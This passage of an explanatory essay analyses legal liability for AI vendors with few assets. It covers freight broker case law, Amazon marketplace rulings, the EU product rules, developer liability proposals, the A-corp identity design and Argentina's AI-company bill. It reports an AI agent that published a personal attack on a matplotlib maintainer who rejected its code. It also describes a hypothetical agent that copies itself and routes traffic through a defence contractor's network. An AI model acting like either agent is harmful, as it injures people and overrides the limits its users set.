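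On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Barrett, writing for the Court, assumed that the law would otherwise bar the claim but held that an exception allowed it to proceed. The exception preserves the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". That authority includes a state's common-law duty of care, and "with respect to" ordinarily means "concerns". A duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so it falls within the exception.

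C.H. Robinson objected that this reading would leave nothing of the ban. The Court answered that the ban would still cover many state rules about prices and routes that have no connection with safety. The broker's better argument was that a separate clause protects brokers on trips within a single state and has no safety exception, so a broker might be liable for a crash on a trip from Ohio to Illinois but not on a trip within Illinois. The Court thought that result less odd than saying that a claim about unsafe trucks had nothing to do with motor vehicle safety.

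Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed with the opinion but called the case close. Kavanaugh doubted that a law about economic deregulation would let brokers operate in a "black hole" without meaningful safety rules. He wrote that brokers who vet carriers reasonably and use reputable ones "should be able to successfully defend" themselves. A victim must also prove proximate cause, a close enough connection between the broker's careless choice and the crash.

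The Court sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit, and no court has found that C.H. Robinson chose Caribe carelessly. Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) points out that each state will now set its own definition of reasonable care. State law can also defeat a claim. Moghaddam cites a 2026 California appeal, *Hu v. XPO Logistics*, in which the broker won because California presumes that a contractor's own employees cannot bring negligent-hiring claims for their injuries.

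### What brokers did next

In July 2026 a Dallas County jury awarded $604 million against C.H. Robinson and two other defendants over a fatal 2021 pile-up in Mississippi. Law360's *Dallas Jury Hits C.H. Robinson With $600M Verdict For Crash* reports that the jury found C.H. Robinson, the broker, partially responsible. A judge later confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

C.H. Robinson says it will win on appeal, and that the carrier had safely completed almost 270 loads for it and had the highest federal safety rating. If it is right about the carrier, the verdict makes Kavanaugh's reassurance look optimistic. But the plaintiffs also argued that C.H. Robinson controlled the shipment, so the jury may have found it liable without thinking its vetting was poor.

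Brokers are already more selective. Daniel Ilg, who runs a brokerage in Illinois, told Bloomberg that his staff used to be able to choose from 15,000 to 18,000 carriers and now have a little over 8,000. His firm now screens carriers only on government safety data and ignores what it knows from years of working with them, because data will stand up better in court. The interview appears in Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026), which also reports that brokers are favouring larger, more established carriers.

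This is early evidence that liability changes whom a solvent party hires. It does not show that the roads have become safer, and Ilg does not think half of the carriers suddenly became dangerous. Some of the carriers he dropped were probably careful firms with thin records. This screening also makes it harder for owners who reopen under a new number to get hired, because a new company has no good data.

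Brokers may also try to pass the cost back to carriers by demanding indemnities, as the reinsurer Gen Re expects. If a small carrier has to buy extra insurance to back its indemnity, it may end up with less of its own money at stake, like Pitchford's borrower.

A broker that supervises a carrier in detail gives a victim grounds to argue that the broker controlled the work and is vicariously liable. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes a "tightrope" between oversight and control. This risk of liability discourages the supervision that would make the vendor safer.

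One solution is to define in advance what a broker must check. In June 2026 the Transportation Intermediaries Association, the brokers' trade group, petitioned the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration for uniform vetting rules and a way to identify high-risk carriers. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks Congress might create a safe harbour for brokers that meet a set standard. Brokers would then know what was expected of them, but would have little reason to do more than the standard required.

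### Would the ruling help against an AI marketplace?

*Montgomery* removed a federal defence that AI marketplaces never had, so it doesn't directly affect them. A court might still borrow the idea that a business matching customers with vendors must choose the vendors carefully, especially where an agent directs physical work, such as flying a delivery drone or sending out an electrician.

The wholesaler would gain less, because the Supreme Court described negligent hiring as a duty that applies to work "carrying a risk of physical harm", and deleting ledgers causes none. Freight clients have had a similar problem. Moghaddam notes that a federal district court in California ruled in 2023 and 2025 that the 1994 law still barred claims against brokers over stolen cargo, because theft does not concern motor vehicles. Those rulings may no longer hold after *Montgomery*. If they do, a careless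 broker's own client cannot sue it over stolen goods, even though an injured motorist can sue it.

A marketplace could also argue that it didn't choose the vendor. C.H. Robinson chose Caribe for the shipment, but a website that lists 300 vendors leaves the choice to the client's agent. That argument is weaker if the site ranks the vendors or decides whose offer arrives first. If AI buyers favour the first offer as strongly as they did in Microsoft's simulated market, a site that controls the order of offers may in practice be choosing the vendor.

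### Amazon and the sellers nobody can find

Many sellers on Amazon's marketplace are hard to bring to court because they are abroad and trade under invented names. Angela Bolger, the plaintiff in *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), bought a replacement laptop battery from a seller called "E-Life". The battery exploded and burned her badly. E-Life was a name used by Lenoge Technology, a Hong Kong company that never appeared in court.

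A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for the battery, as a shop would be, because Amazon had stored it, taken Bolger's payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. The court also reasoned that Amazon might be the only firm in the chain that an injured buyer could reach, and that it could press sellers to make their products safer and could spread the cost of injuries among them. A second California court went further in *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), holding that Amazon could be strictly liable for a hoverboard that the seller, rather than Amazon, had shipped.

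Other states have ruled for Amazon, so a buyer's chance of compensation depends heavily on where she lives. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler in Texas had swallowed a battery from a remote control, and the Chinese seller never answered the family. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote but never owned it. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that Amazon was not a "seller" under the state's product liability law, because a seller must at some point give up title to the product. Ohio's Supreme Court had also ruled for Amazon in 2020, in a case about caffeine powder that killed a teenager.

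In September 2021 Amazon began requiring sellers with more than $10,000 of sales in a month to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance that also covers Amazon. It also promised to pay injury and property claims under $1,000. Amazon announced the change a year after *Bolger*, which suggests that the lawsuits mattered, though a company of its size had other reasons to want insured sellers.

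Strict product liability does not normally cover services, so even *Bolger* would not help the wholesaler against a marketplace that had listed the migration business. The insurance rule is easier to copy because a marketplace handles every order, so it can automatically check a vendor's policy before each job and suspend any vendor whose cover has lapsed.

However, Amazon's sales threshold would work badly for AI vendors. A migration business that charges $500 a job could do 19 jobs a month without reaching $10,000 in sales. If each job carried a 10 per cent risk of destroying the client's records, the expected loss would be $190,000 a month. An owner could also stay under the threshold by dividing her sales among several accounts, unless the marketplace noticed they were connected. A better threshold would depend on how much harm a job could do.

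### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles part of this question for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and programs used online, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

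When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the firm that stored and shipped the product. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible firm in the EU within a month of the victim's request. An online platform is liable on the same terms only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. A marketplace that clearly displays each vendor's name can therefore often avoid liability.

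These substitutes help more when the manufacturer is far away than when it is broke. If a software company in Lyon has only €4,000, the victim has no importer to sue instead. The victim can still sue the maker of a defective component, which may be the supplier of the AI model, and each liable firm owes the full amount. If all of them are insolvent or have closed, the directive allows but does not require member states to use or set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

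The directive does not cover a business client's losses. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or damage to certain property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. If a defective AI agent destroys the wholesaler's ledgers, the wholesaler would therefore have to rely on its contract or on national law, whereas a family whose photographs were destroyed may have a claim under the directive.

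The warehouse workers would do little better, because the directive does not compensate people who lose only money. It also covers products but not services, so a firm that converts files for a fee falls outside it unless it also supplies the software. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Making AI developers pay

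The richest firm behind a vendor with few assets is usually the developer of the AI model it uses. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for American states that would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability across the AI supply chain, so a victim could collect the whole award from any liable firm. The bill comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI. In its summary of a companion bill, the institute accuses developers of using contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

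*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would instead reduce developers' liability. Developers could choose to be certified by government-authorised private bodies, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. If a customer who misused a model had no money, the victim might then have no one to recover damages from. The proposal relies on certifiers, rather than the threat of liability, to make developers guard against misuse.

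Developers are well placed to fix a model that deletes files without asking, so it makes sense to hold them liable for defects in the model. It is much harder for them to know whether a vendor makes backups. If a developer had to pay for mistakes like a missing backup, it would probably raise prices for careful and careless vendors alike, as Pitchford's lenders do.

A third proposal addresses disasters too large for even a developer to pay for. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) suggests that if one leading developer causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages, the others should pay the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and revenue from AI. The idea comes from the funds through which American insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor.

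Friedman hopes that the developers would police one another. A company that may have to pay for a rival's disaster has reason to demand audits, agree on safety standards and share tools that prevent accidents. The developers could also set up a joint insurer, as large American law firms have done, and charge safer members less.

The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take more risks if its rivals will share the bill. Friedman would limit this by making the rivals pay only once the developer at fault has run out of money. That developer would still lose as much as it does today. But if a leading developer fails, its staff and technology could go to a less scrupulous competitor, so Friedman also considers making the rivals pay earlier and treating the money as a loan.

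Other problems are harder to fix. Computing power and revenue are crude measures of risk, so a careful developer with a large model might pay more than a reckless one with a small model. Rivals also guard the information they would need to judge one another, and they could use joint safety agreements to keep out newcomers. Friedman proposes an exemption from antitrust law, which would make the agreements easier to reach but could also make it easier to exclude newcomers. The scheme also depends on courts holding the first developer liable.

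The scheme covers catastrophes at a few rich companies and would work badly for small vendors. Suppose 1,000 migration businesses with $4,000 each had to cover one another's losses, and each did one careless job. About 100 of the jobs would fail, causing $10 million of harm. Even if the scheme took all $4 million the firms own, victims would recover only 40 per cent of their losses. No owner would inspect 999 competitors to protect her $4,000.

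### The client on both sides

The wholesaler gains when a marketplace has to pay for the wholesaler's lost ledgers, even if the work then costs more. But when the migration business harms someone else, the wholesaler may be the solvent party that the victim can sue.

Freight clients, known as shippers, are already in this position. Hanson Bridgett notes that plaintiffs have begun to argue that shippers chose their brokers carelessly, and that the logic of *Montgomery* "does not stop at the broker". The law firm McCarter & English replies that the ruling changes nothing for shippers, because victims could always sue them but have had trouble proving that the shipper's choice caused the crash. For example, the court dismissed Costco from an earlier case against C.H. Robinson. Large shippers have long protected themselves by setting standards for their brokers and requiring insurance and indemnities.

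Liability of this kind would remove the wholesaler's incentive to choose a vendor with few assets, which is cheaper only while strangers bear the loss. If the wholesaler has to pay whatever the vendor cannot, the vendor with $4,000 costs it $10,000 on average, and a solvent one costs it $3,303. The wholesaler would then have reason to look for a vendor that strangers could collect from. Under a negligent-selection rule, it would have that reason only if a court thought, as the court in *Becker* did, that a reasonable client checks a vendor's ability to pay.

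Clients also face the tension between oversight and control. A wholesaler whose agent asks for proof of insurance and a tested backup is choosing its vendor carefully. But if its agent also approves every command that the vendor's agent runs, a court might decide that the wholesaler controlled the work and hold it vicariously liable. If the wholesaler never knew about a sub-vendor, a victim would struggle to prove that the wholesaler chose the sub-vendor carelessly or controlled its work. A client could therefore reduce its exposure by letting its first-tier vendor do all the hiring and asking no questions, unless courts decide that failing to ask is careless.

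## Tying a vendor to an accountable person

Before the wholesaler can sue anyone, it has to find out whose agent deleted its files. It then needs an address for the court papers and a court with authority over the defendant. It can sue a company without knowing who owns it. But if the company turns out to have no assets, the wholesaler needs the owner's name to ask a court to pierce the veil or to look for her next company.

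Arbel and colleagues use a hypothetical case set in 2030 to show how hard the first step could become. A householder lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route.

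In a simpler case in February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. Shambaugh could see the agent's account but not who ran it. Someone later claimed to be the operator but didn't give a name. An American victim can sue an unknown "John Doe" and ask the court to make a website disclose what it knows about an account, but that may be only an email address.

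### Identifiers for agents

Identifiers could help tie a vendor to an accountable person. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up details such as its safety certificates, and after an accident an investigator could find out whom to contact.

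Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's act and a person "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which groups agents that share a goal so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Their example is a pair of twins who are each happy if either succeeds. Fining one twin achieves little, because she can give her money to the other beforehand, so a court has to treat the two as one.

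An owner with ten companies is in the same position as the twins. Each company may have its own registration number and accounts, but she gains if any of them does well. A scheme that identifies companies perfectly can therefore miss the person whose behaviour it needs to change.

### How an A-corp works

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), to supply both kinds of identity. People own it and AI agents run it. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

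An A-corp starts with an identifiable human owner, whom the founders must disclose when they register it. If the owner sells the company, the sale takes effect only once the public record shows it.

The owner then gives an AI manager a private cryptographic key, which the manager uses to sign whatever the company does. Anything the company does without a valid signature has no legal effect. A bank or client checks the signature against a national register in a fraction of a second, as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.

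The manager can also issue tokens that give other agents narrower powers. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. The register could publish these limits so that any transaction outside them fails, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.

Every act signed with the company's key counts as the company's own. The company cannot argue that a sub-agent went beyond its job, because the law does not recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor. If the act causes harm, a court can seize the company's property. Arbel and colleagues expect this threat to make the company's agents guard the key and supervise the agents they hire.

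In the wholesaler's chain, the bookkeeper could give the migration business a token that lets it read and copy the ledgers but not delete them. If the wholesaler's storage system enforced that limit, the deletion would fail and nobody would lose $100,000, however little money the vendor had. Such limits may be the most valuable part of the design for a client, and they don't require a new kind of company, since office software already uses tokens like this.

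The signatures would also leave a record of who authorised each step, which would help the wholesaler prove that the deletion came from the migration business and not the bookkeeper. They would not show whether anyone had made a backup, or give the wholesaler a contract with a sub-vendor it never hired.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt the form voluntarily, so they propose eventually requiring it for agents that deal with the public. Businesses would also have to check an agent's credentials, and a business that didn't might share liability for harm the agent caused. The bookkeeper would then have good reason to refuse an anonymous sub-vendor. A milder version would cover only fields such as finance and healthcare, or activities such as driving that can hurt strangers.

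### Why the owners keep limited liability

An A-corp's owner would ordinarily lose no more than her stake. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit because owners often cannot foresee or prevent what an agent does, and making them pay in those cases would deter nothing and might be unfair. They also think that where an owner could have prevented the harm, existing law already makes her liable in many cases, through veil piercing, for her own instructions, or for carelessly creating a dangerous system.

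Their other reason is that limited liability would attract people to the A-corp while it remained voluntary. That seems weak, because an owner can already get limited liability from an ordinary LLC without disclosing her name. She would gain little from choosing an A-corp, which would make her name public, unless banks and clients insisted on one.

The first reason applies to some accidents better than others. The owner of the migration business may not have foreseen that her agent would produce empty files, but she could have paid $500 for a checked backup. A court might find her personally careless for not buying one. If it treats the decision as the company's, however, she risks only $4,000.

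Arbel and colleagues would change the rule if experience showed that owners were escaping too much liability. Courts could pierce the corporate veil more readily and hold owners responsible for their agents more often, as they hold employers responsible for employees. If that failed, a legislature could remove the A-corp's limited liability altogether.

Unlimited liability would help with some owners. Suppose the owner of the migration business has $15,000 in savings that a court could reach. With $19,000 at stake under strict liability, she would spend $642 on care in the worked example, and the accident risk would fall from 10 to 5.3 per cent. If she had no savings, unlimited liability would have no effect.

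### An owner who is poor, abroad or a front

The wholesaler would quickly find a poor owner through the register, but would then learn that the owner's company has $4,000. The proposal sets no minimum capital. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and wind it down.

An AI manager does not solve this problem either. If it considers only the company's money, it has the same reason to skip the backup as a human owner. It might take more care if closing the company would end its chance of achieving its goals, but the owner can move the same agent, with its instructions and files, to her next company.

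An owner abroad is harder to reach even when she has money. A register entry would have named the Hong Kong seller of Angela Bolger's exploding battery, but would not have brought it to a California court. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's A-corps if these meet minimum standards, and that large countries start on their own by requiring registration for access to their markets. A court could then seize whatever money the company kept in a local bank or was still owed by local clients, which helps a claimant who acts before the owner withdraws it.

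A front is the hardest case. Suppose the owner pays her cousin $500 to register as the owner instead of her. The certificate on each act correctly identifies the company, and the register correctly records what the cousin declared, but neither names the real owner, who still decides whether to make backups. The face scans in Motus, the American trucking register, have the same weakness.

The arrangement carries some risk for her. Because a transfer of ownership counts only when recorded, the cousin could keep the profits and she would struggle to object, though this is less likely between relatives who trust each other. Investigators could also trace the fees from the company's account to hers, but that would cost more than a $4,000 company is worth to the wholesaler. A public authority that can pursue many such owners has a better reason to pay for the search.

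### Argentina's bill for companies without people

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul Argentina's 1972 company law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would allow companies run by AI agents, with or without human shareholders.

Milei argued for limited liability in a *Financial Times* article, summarised in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). He called it a precondition for AI systems that use their own judgement in unpredictable settings, and compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 ruling in which a federal court in California found that a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) could count as a general partnership, whose members are personally liable for its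 debts. A DAO governs itself through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain. Under Milei's plan, companies would still have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from them.

The bill relied on people more than that description suggests. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports lawyers' readings of the bill's most autonomous company form, which resembles a DAO. According to the lawyers, this form needed a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

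The promoter's duty could be much narrower than "unlimited" implies. If it covers only debts from setting up the company, it would not help a client whose records the company's agent destroys two years later. Even under a broader duty, a client could recover no more than the promoter owns, and founders who want to avoid paying claims could choose a promoter with no assets.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that taking a clearly accountable human out of a company's decisions creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Harari turned Milei's comparison against him, recalling that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing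 than a laptop.

Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials could pursue a named company instead of software that nobody answers for. Arbel and colleagues defend the A-corp on similar grounds. A name helps, but a victim who can name the company still needs somebody who can pay, and pursuing the company deters carelessness only if someone who controls it has something to lose. Harari's objection is stronger on that point.

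*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that Argentine critics also raised concerns about liability and money laundering when Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, presented it to a Senate committee in June. The debate then stalled until August, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026). *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (La Arena, 2026) reports that Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-chair, warned that nobody would answer for harm.

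On 19 August the government backed down. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person. The original text had no such requirement, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). Bullrich spoke of "physical" control by humans, but both iProfesional and El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) report that the responsible person could be a natural or a legal person, and a legal person can be another company.

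Letting a legal person, such as a company, serve as the responsible party could undo the reform. An owner could name a second company with $4,000 as the responsible party for the first, and a claimant would have two companies to sue, both with almost no assets. Bullrich wants the responsible party to be competent to control automated systems, but a competent party may still be unable to pay damages. The requirement would be stronger if a legal person had to name a human behind it, or show insurance or capital in proportion to the possible harm.

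Congress had not passed the bill by late September, and the news agency EFE still described it as a bill on the 27th. Experts told EFE that the bill could turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

### American states that rule out AI personhood

Some American states have instead legislated against AI personhood. Idaho prohibited granting personhood to artificial intelligence in 2022, and Utah has barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it since 2024. Both laws also cover animals and parts of nature.

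*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. Human beings have rights because of what they are, and the law recognises those rights. Companies are persons only because the law creates them to organise people's rights and debts. The A-corp belongs to the second kind. The company would be the legal person, and the agents inside it would have no legal standing.

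A ban on AI personhood therefore may not stop software from running an ordinary LLC, although a court could read such a ban more broadly. The ban does make it harder for an owner to argue that her agent is the proper defendant, but it doesn't affect a company with a human owner and $4,000, which is the form thin vendors already take.

### What would make starting again expensive

In the earlier example, the owner without a reputation has $2,500 to lose, but taking care is worthwhile for her only if she has more than $10,000 at stake. Identifying her matters because of what others can then do to her, since it does not by itself change either figure.

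Clients could pay her less or refuse to hire her. If a failure followed her from company to company and cost her $12,000 in future profit, she would have $14,500 at stake even as a newcomer. But clients would need to see her name before hiring her. Arbel and colleagues want ownership on the public record, but they say an agent's credential need not show the client who the owner is in an ordinary transaction, just as a shop taking a card payment relies on the bank to know the customer. That privacy would protect honest owners but weaken this deterrent, unless the register at least showed earlier failures.

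Successor liability, which makes a new company pay an old one's debts, adds the new company's assets to what the owner can lose. If those assets are worth $2,000, the owner's possible loss rises to only $4,500. The rule works better against a business that has to keep valuable equipment or cash on hand. Good identification would at least cut the cost of proving that the two companies have the same owner.

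A ban on running companies can be a harsher penalty for an owner. British courts can disqualify an unfit director of an insolvent company for two to fifteen years. Since 2021 the authorities have also been able to investigate directors of dissolved companies, which matters when owners walk away without a formal insolvency. A director who breaks the ban by running another company commits a crime and can become personally liable for that company's debts. American law has no equally general ban for small private companies.

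A separate British rule stops directors of a company in insolvent liquidation from reusing its name for five years without permission. This protects customers from an owner who wants to keep the old firm's goodwill, but it does little to restrain the owner of a disposable vendor, who wants to drop the old name anyway.

Suppose running vendors earns an owner $5,000 a year more than her next-best job. A five-year ban then costs her about $21,600 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. If a ban followed every accident, she would spend $861 on care. But authorities investigate only some failures, and she spends nothing on care unless a ban follows at least about 35 per cent of accidents.

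Criminal penalties can influence someone with no money, because she can still be imprisoned. If she regards a conviction as equivalent to losing $200,000, a 5 per cent chance of being convicted after an accident adds $10,000 to the accident's expected cost to her.

| What follows an accident | Average cost to the owner | Care | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opens a new company | $2,500 | $0 | 10% |
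| The new company must pay too | $4,500 | $0 | 10% |
| Her record follows her | $14,500 | $372 | 6.9% |
| A ban after one accident in ten | $4,600 | $0 | 10% |
| A ban after every accident | $23,600 | $861 | 4.2% |
| A 5 per cent chance of conviction | $12,500 | $223 | 8% |

These figures are invented, but they show why the certainty of a sanction matters as much as its severity. They apply only if the owner cannot continue trading under her cousin's name. If she can, the ban or the bad record costs her little more than the fee she pays him.

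Criminal law is better suited to that kind of evasion than to the accident itself. Losing a client's files through ordinary carelessness is rarely a crime, and few people would want to imprison a bookkeeper for it. Lying to a register or hiding assets from a creditor is deliberate, and a prosecutor can prove it without showing how many backups a careful vendor would have made. Arbel and colleagues would therefore make it a crime to present fraudulent credentials. A similar penalty for registering as a false owner would give the cousin a reason to refuse the $500.
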